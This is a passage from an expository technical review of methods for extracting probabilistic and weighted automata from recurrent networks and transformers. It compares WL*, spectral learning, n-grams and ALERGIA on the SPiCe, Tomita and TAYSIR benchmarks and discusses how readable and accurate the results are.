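WL* could not find the one-state automaton, because it compares prefixes with each other and 0.4 is not t-equal to 0.6. With a perfect equivalence query and no limits, it would never stop. Each of its states would give exactly 0.4 or exactly 0.6, and a finite automaton with one token eventually repeats itself, so it could never match the whole list, which never settles into a repeating pattern. In practice, sampling would probably end the run early, because fewer than one string in 800 from this model reaches ten tokens.

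Fixed intervals do no better here, because guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.15 takes at least seven intervals, which separate 0.4 from 0.6 and make the number of classes infinite. Three intervals would put both values in the middle one and give a single state, but would guarantee only a tolerance of 1/3. An equivalence relation has the advantage of giving a clear condition for when learning succeeds, and a unique smallest answer when it does. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that learning with tolerances needs more theory.

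### Exact learning without a tolerance

Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024), in *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*, removed the approximation. Their table holds the weights of whole strings, and two rows match if one is a constant multiple of the other. In the two-state parity PDFA, putting a 0 in front of any string multiplies its probability by 0.7, because reading a 0 leaves the machine in the "even" state. The row for the prefix 0 is therefore 0.7 times the row for the empty prefix, and the two prefixes share a state. Ignoring the constant keeps long strings comparable, which WL* does by using last-token probabilities.

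If some deterministic weighted automaton generates the target exactly, the algorithm finds a smallest one. Its running time is at most proportional to $N^5M^2|\Sigma|^2$, where $N$ is the number of states in that automaton, $M$ is the length of the longest counterexample and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of tokens. WL* has no comparable guarantee of finishing or of returning a smallest automaton.

But trained networks hardly ever meet this condition, because small variations in their probabilities keep rows from being exact multiples of each other. The exact algorithm therefore has the same problem as unmodified L*. Pasti and colleagues acknowledge that many language models have no efficient finite-state form. They write that in practice one may have to learn a simplified version of the model, and they cite the 2019 paper for this.

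### Transformers and constrained language models

WL* needs only next-token probabilities, so it can also query a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The guarantees still hold because their proofs don't depend on the network's internals. But Weiss and colleagues warn that the analogy with automata does not hold for transformers. An RNN replaces one fixed-size state with another at each token, much like a PDFA, while a transformer uses all the earlier tokens and stores more information as the sequence grows.

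Vocabulary size is another obstacle. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 50,000 tokens. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by restricting what GPT-2 could generate. They paired it with a small automaton that lists the symbols allowed at each step, sometimes kept only the most likely of these, and rescaled the probabilities. They then learned a PDFA of the combined system.

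The restrictions give many symbols a probability of exactly zero. The team's algorithm, Omit-Zero, is a version of QuaNT that skips continuations that can't occur. On random PDFAs with about 1,000 states, it was around 24 times faster than standard QuaNT. Since an exact equivalence check is impossible for GPT-2, Omit-Zero looks for counterexamples on random walks through the proposed automaton.

One case study tested for gender bias. The allowed sentences began "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and ended with one of ten fields, such as medicine or art. The team kept the two most likely fields in each case. They ran the study with two settings of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One setting adds a space before each word, which makes "medicine" a single token. In the other, "medicine" becomes three tokens, so its probability is the product of three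 token probabilities.

| Sentence | With added space | Without added space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Engineering is in the top two only for the man in one setting and only for the woman in the other. An apparent bias in one of these automata would therefore be partly an effect of the tokenizer. The study is also a weak test of automaton learning, because it allows so few sentences that one could query GPT-2 directly.

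In the other, more informative case study, the team generated 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from each of two models: the restricted GPT-2 and a PDFA learned with 100 intervals and a 30-second limit. When only single digits were allowed, statistical tests found no significant difference in the numbers' values (p-values from 0.49 to 0.86) or lengths (p-value 0.99).

The results were mixed when the team allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and raised the limit to 300 seconds. With the numbers sorted into ten bins by their first decimal digit, the PDFA still matched GPT-2 (p = 0.76), but Outlines, an existing tool for constrained generation, clearly did not. With 20 bins, or a test on the exact values, the PDFA also differed clearly from GPT-2. The PDFA took 308 seconds for learning and sampling together, while Outlines took 400.

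The 2026 method of da Silva and Yovine, who both worked on the GPT-2 study, learns from models that only accept or reject a string, so it has no probabilities to compare.

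## Tests against spectral learning, n-grams and a sample-based learner

Weiss and colleagues compared WL* with three other ways of turning a trained network into a simpler model: spectral learning, n-grams and ALERGIA, which learns a PDFA from samples. WL* did best on most of the small artificial languages. On real-world data, such as text and software, n-grams beat every other method by a wide margin.

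### How spectral extraction works

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, had already used spectral learning to extract WFAs from black-box models. Their method starts from the Hankel matrix, which has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, like the infinite table behind L*. The entry in row $p$, column $s$ is the probability of the complete string $ps$. Here is a corner of the matrix for the two-state parity PDFA from the first section:

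| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 11 | 0.014 | 0.0098 |

The rows for 0 and 11 are the row for ε multiplied by 0.7 and 0.14. The row for 1 is not a multiple of it, because the machine is in the other state after reading 1. Every other row is a multiple of one of these two, so the matrix has rank 2. By a classical theorem, the rank of such a matrix is finite exactly when some WFA computes the function, and the smallest such WFA has as many states as the rank. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) presents this theorem as central to spectral learning.

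Extraction then takes four steps:

1. Choose finite sets of prefixes and suffixes and query the network to fill in a block $H$ of the matrix. For each token $\sigma$, fill in a second block $H_\sigma$ with the probabilities of the strings $p\sigma s$.
2. Compute a singular value decomposition of $H$ and keep only the $r$ largest singular values, which gives $H \approx UDV^\top$.
3. Split this into two factors. $UD^{1/2}$ has a row of $r$ numbers for each prefix, and $D^{1/2}V^\top$ has a column of $r$ numbers for each suffix. The row and column for the empty string become the WFA's initial and final vectors.
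4. Compute the matrix for each token as $M_\sigma = D^{-1/2}U^\top H_\sigma V D^{-1/2}$. Multiplying a prefix's vector by it gives approximately the vector for that prefix followed by $\sigma$.

If the function has rank $r$ and the chosen block captures that full rank, the WFA is exact. A trained network's matrix usually has a higher rank, so step 2 discards part of it, keeping the squared error in the matrix entries as small as possible. The resulting weights may not be positive or add up to 1.

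A small error in the extracted WFA can give long strings negative weights. Suppose the target has one token and stops with probability 0.5 at each step, so a string of $n$ tokens has probability $0.5 \times 0.5^n$, and the extracted two-state WFA gives it the weight $0.5 \times 0.5^n - 0.001 \times 0.8^n$. For the empty string, this weight is 0.499 instead of 0.5. But the error term shrinks more slowly than the true probability, so every string of 14 or more tokens gets a negative weight.

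*Interpolated Spectral NGram Language Models* (2019) lists two further difficulties with spectral learning for language. Capturing long-range dependencies requires statistics on long substrings, which makes the matrices very large. The method also minimises a different quantity from the probabilistic measures used to judge language models.

### N-grams and ALERGIA

An n-gram model is a PDFA whose structure is fixed in advance. Its state is the last $n-1$ tokens, and its probabilities come from counting which tokens follow each such window in a sample. With $n = 3$, the probability of c after ab is the number of times abc occurs divided by the number of times ab occurs. Building the model requires only these counts, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with $n$.

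ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, arranges the sampled strings in a tree of prefixes and merges two nodes when the tokens that follow them have similar frequencies. It has to use samples to estimate the probabilities that WL* gets by querying the network, which can take a lot of data. Weiss and colleagues cite a later method of the same family that needs about 13 million samples to learn a PDFA with two states and two tokens.

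### Networks, languages and scores

All the networks were two-layer LSTMs, with state vectors of 20 to 100 numbers per layer. Weiss and colleagues trained ten of them on data from SPiCe, the next-symbol prediction competition, which includes artificial languages and natural-language, software and biological sequences. They trained seven more on probabilistic versions of the Tomita grammars, in which each state of the original DFA ends the string with probability 0.05. Accepting states are more likely to emit 0 than 1, and the other states are more likely to emit 1.

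The last three networks learned "unbounded history languages" (UHLs), which the team added because n-grams had performed so well. No fixed window of recent tokens is enough to predict these languages. UHL 1 moves through a cycle of nine states whatever token it reads, so the next-token distribution depends only on the position in the string. UHL 2 does the same with five states and five tokens. UHL 3 keeps track of whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even.

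Two scores measure how well each extracted model imitates its network. The word error rate (WER) is the share of positions at which the two disagree on the likeliest next token, over 2,000 strings sampled from the network. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares rankings. If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the extracted model's $k$ likeliest tokens after a prefix $w$, and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the network's, the score is

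$$\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{k} P(a_n \mid w)/\log_2(n+1)}{\sum_{n=1}^{k} P(b_n \mid w)/\log_2(n+1)},$$

where $P$ is the network's probability. The team averaged this over 2,000 prefixes, with $k = 5$ for SPiCe and $k = 2$ for the UHLs.

Neither score involves the true language, so a model can score perfectly by copying a badly trained network. The scores also don't check the extracted model's probabilities, which the tolerance in WL* controls. Weiss and colleagues avoided perplexity, the usual probabilistic measure, because spectral learning may not return probabilities.

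NDCG also penalizes ranking errors only slightly when the top probabilities are close. If the network gives two tokens probabilities of 0.525 and 0.425 and the extracted model ranks them in the wrong order, it still scores 0.95. The table below therefore gives WER, where lower is better.

| Language | Tokens | WL* | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA | States found by WL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
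| UHL 1 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.129 | 0.004 | 9 |
| UHL 2 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.120 | 0.023 | 5 |
| UHL 3 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.189 | 0.020 | 4 |
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.353 | 4,988 |
| SPiCe 1 (t = 0.05) | 20 | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.376 | 152 |
| SPiCe 1 (t = 0.1) | 20 | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.376 | 1 |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.419 | 962 |
| SPiCe 3 | 10 | 0.327 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 675 |
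| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 4,999 |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.285 | 0.687 | 5,000 |
| SPiCe 7 | 20 | 0.626 | 0.801 | 0.441 | 0.735 | 4,996 |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.123 | 0.501 | 4,992 |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.348 | 0.810 | 4,987 |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 | 0.641 | 4,999 |

### Small languages with long memories

WL* recovered the exact structure of all three UHLs, with 9, 5 and 4 states, in 15 to 73 seconds. It also recovered all seven Tomita machines in about a minute each, with a WER of 0. Spectral learning was almost as accurate on these languages, but its WFAs for the UHLs needed 44 to 80 states to reach their best WER. ALERGIA's error rates were also low, but it never recovered the original structure.

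The n-grams got 12% to 19% of predictions wrong on the UHLs. The window length explains the error on UHL 3. The best n-gram there had $n = 6$, so its window covers the whole string for the first few tokens and it can count correctly. After that, the best it can do is predict 0, the more likely token in three of the four states. Counting and then predicting 0 would give an error rate of about 0.186, close to the measured 0.189.

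WL* succeeded only narrowly on UHL 3, despite the zero in the table. Three of the language's states give the symbols 0 and 1 probabilities of 0.525 and 0.425, and the fourth reverses them. Each symbol's two probabilities differ by exactly 0.1, so they count as t-equal at the tolerance the team used. If WL* had used the true probabilities and exact arithmetic, it would have accepted a single state. It found four, so the trained network must have made the difference slightly larger, at least after some prefixes.

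### The SPiCe grammars

WL* had a lower WER than spectral learning on eight of the ten SPiCe grammars, all except 0 and 9. But n-grams beat WL* on six of the ten, often by a lot. On SPiCe 14, the n-gram disagreed with the network on 7.9% of predictions and WL* on 44.2%. By NDCG, n-grams led on seven grammars, the same six plus SPiCe 0. On SPiCe 9, even ALERGIA was very slightly better than WL*.

According to Weiss and colleagues, n-grams do well because in many real languages the last few tokens carry most of the information about the next one. The SPiCe 14 result supports this directly, since five tokens of context were enough to reproduce 92% of the network's top choices.

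WL* is poorly suited to exploiting locality. An n-gram model pools everything that followed a window of tokens, wherever in the string the window occurred. WL* takes prefixes in order of probability, and a prefix is never more probable than a shorter prefix of itself, so a limited table holds mostly short prefixes. Even at length three, 27 tokens give 19,683 possible prefixes. Further into a string, the automaton depends on transitions that WL* made by matching a new row to an old one, and these matches may be poor.

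The comparison is not quite even. Weiss and colleagues capped WL* at 5,000 prefixes, while the best-scoring n-gram tables for the six grammars held between 44,533 and 186,601 windows. An n-gram with $n = 3$ would have fitted under the same cap for every alphabet in the test (60 tokens give 3,661 windows), but the paper lists only the best $n$ for each score. Picking the best $n$, or the best rank for spectral learning, after seeing the scores also helps those two methods.

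The team adjusted WL* for the three grammars on which it clearly won. For SPiCe 2 and 3 they set the suffix threshold to zero, and for SPiCe 1 they used the lower tolerance and zero thresholds described earlier. The one-state automaton from the default settings always predicts the same token, so its WER of 0.376 is the error rate of a constant guess. The n-gram and the WFA did only a little better, while WL* with the new settings had an error rate of 0.093.

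The team's original rule for choosing $t$ also gives 0.05 here, so the value was not purely tuned to the result. Still, someone extracting an automaton from an unfamiliar network would have to notice that the first answer was too simple. That was easy here because the automaton had only one state, but it would be much harder to notice that an automaton with 40 states should have had 150.

### The reviews and the changed abstract

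The conference reviewers saw results only for SPiCe 0–3, where WL* looked strongest. One asked why the paper covered four of the 16 data sets and whether the other twelve were too hard. Another called the experiments inconclusive, noting that SPiCe 1–3 were the simplest synthetic examples and that SPiCe 0 had not counted towards the competition's scores, and asked how the choice of $t$ affected the results. The third reviewer, who liked the paper, asked for a comparison with methods that learn from samples and wondered whether the method would scale, since the vocabularies had at most 20 tokens. The meta-reviewer praised the paper's novel ideas but judged that the methods "appear not yet to be practical".

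The full paper addresses several of these points. It adds six SPiCe grammars and ALERGIA, and n-grams won on all six of the new grammars. In the abstract on the proceedings website, Weiss and colleagues still claim a WER and NDCG better than or equal to those of n-grams and WFAs. In the preprint's abstract, they drop the claim about n-grams and say that WL* often scores better than spectral extraction and that PDFAs are more expressive than n-grams. The UHLs support the claim about expressiveness. On their conference poster, they state more bluntly that n-grams "dominate over all methods on real world tasks".

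### Reading four states and reading five thousand

Accuracy is only part of the case for WL*, because a PDFA is also supposed to be something a person can read. This is UHL 3, whose structure WL* recovered exactly and whose probabilities it matched to within 0.1:

| State | P(0) | P(1) | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.425 | B | C |
| B | 0.525 | 0.425 | A | D |
| C | 0.525 | 0.425 | D | A |
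| D | 0.425 | 0.525 | C | B |

A reader can work out the rule from the table, but could not see it in a list of an LSTM's weights. Reading a 0 swaps A with B and C with D, and reading a 1 swaps A with C and B with D. The machine starts in A, so it is in D exactly when it has read an odd number of 0s and an odd number of 1s. D is the only state in which the next token is more likely to be 1 than 0.

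The automaton for SPiCe 4 has 4,999 states and 33 tokens, which makes about 165,000 transitions. Reading them at one per second would take almost two days, and the states have no names to indicate what they represent. Readers can also infer little about the language from the automaton's size. Apart from the prefixes of counterexamples, a prefix gets a row only if it matches no existing row, so a table that grows to 5,000 rows produces nearly 5,000 states. A larger cap would probably have produced a larger automaton. The extracted automaton disagrees with the network on 30% of its predictions.

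The alternatives are no easier to read. The best WFA for SPiCe 4 has only 450 states, but it has a 450-by-450 matrix for each token, or about 6.7 million numbers in all. The n-gram has 186,601 windows, but each has a plain meaning (what tends to follow those five tokens), so a person can look up one case without reading the rest.

### The 2023 TAYSIR competition

Four years later, a competition tested extraction methods on networks that the participants had not trained. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes its language-modelling track, which had ten scored networks, nine recurrent and one transformer. The networks were trained on data from SPiCe or from PAutomaC, an earlier competition with artificial languages. Participants could submit any kind of model. Half of the score was the model's mean squared error against the network, multiplied by a large constant,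 and the other half was the model's memory use and running time as fractions of the network's.

The organisers supplied a spectral baseline based on Eyraud and Ayache's *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (2021). The top two teams beat it on every network. Both used algorithms related to L*, though not WL* itself.

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) describe the winning method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They sorted the values that the network gave on known sequences, divided them into between 10 and 200 groups of equal size, and used the groups as labels. Because there are finitely many labels, ordinary L* or a tree-based variant can learn a machine that predicts them. The resulting machines had 55 to 1,412 states, with the largest extracted from the transformer. They are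 not PDFAs, because each state outputs the average value of its group.

The runners-up used QuaNT, the interval-based algorithm from the previous section. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) reports that the PDFAs they extracted had only 4 to 218 states. None passed the team's own statistical test, which allowed disagreement with the network on about 1% of samples, and running the extraction for hours made the results worse. Eyraud and colleagues write that the winning team won every task, but in their results the QuaNT team came first on one, a network trained on software data.

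These scores are weaker evidence for L*-style methods than the ranking suggests. The errors appear to be measured on the probabilities of whole strings, which are close to zero for long strings. On one biological task, a five-state PDFA had a scaled error of about $10^{-33}$ on the validation data, but a model that returned zero for every string would presumably have done very well too. WL* compares last-token probabilities to avoid this problem. The memory score was also flawed, because even an empty model used about 120 megabytes and the leading entries all used 117 to 120.

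### A spectral route from transformers to automata

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) extends spectral extraction to transformers in two stages. The first stage converts the transformer to an RNN. A transformer's attention step computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token so far, with weights that depend on how well each token's "key" matches the current token's "query". An RNN can compute the same average by carrying the average so far and the total weight so far from token to token. (The printed construction divides by the total weight once too often, but omitting the last division fixes it.) The second stage extracts a WFA from this RNN with the four spectral steps above.

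The conversion covers only single-layer transformers, defined without the feed-forward networks and position information that real ones have. The RNN also needs the last token's query from the first step. To read a string from left to right without knowing its last token, it would have to keep a separate average for every token in the vocabulary.

The size of the matrix is the bigger obstacle. The method uses every prefix and suffix up to a chosen length, so the matrix grows exponentially with that length. With 20 tokens and a maximum length of three, it has about 71 million entries. With GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it has about $6 \times 10^{18}$. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.
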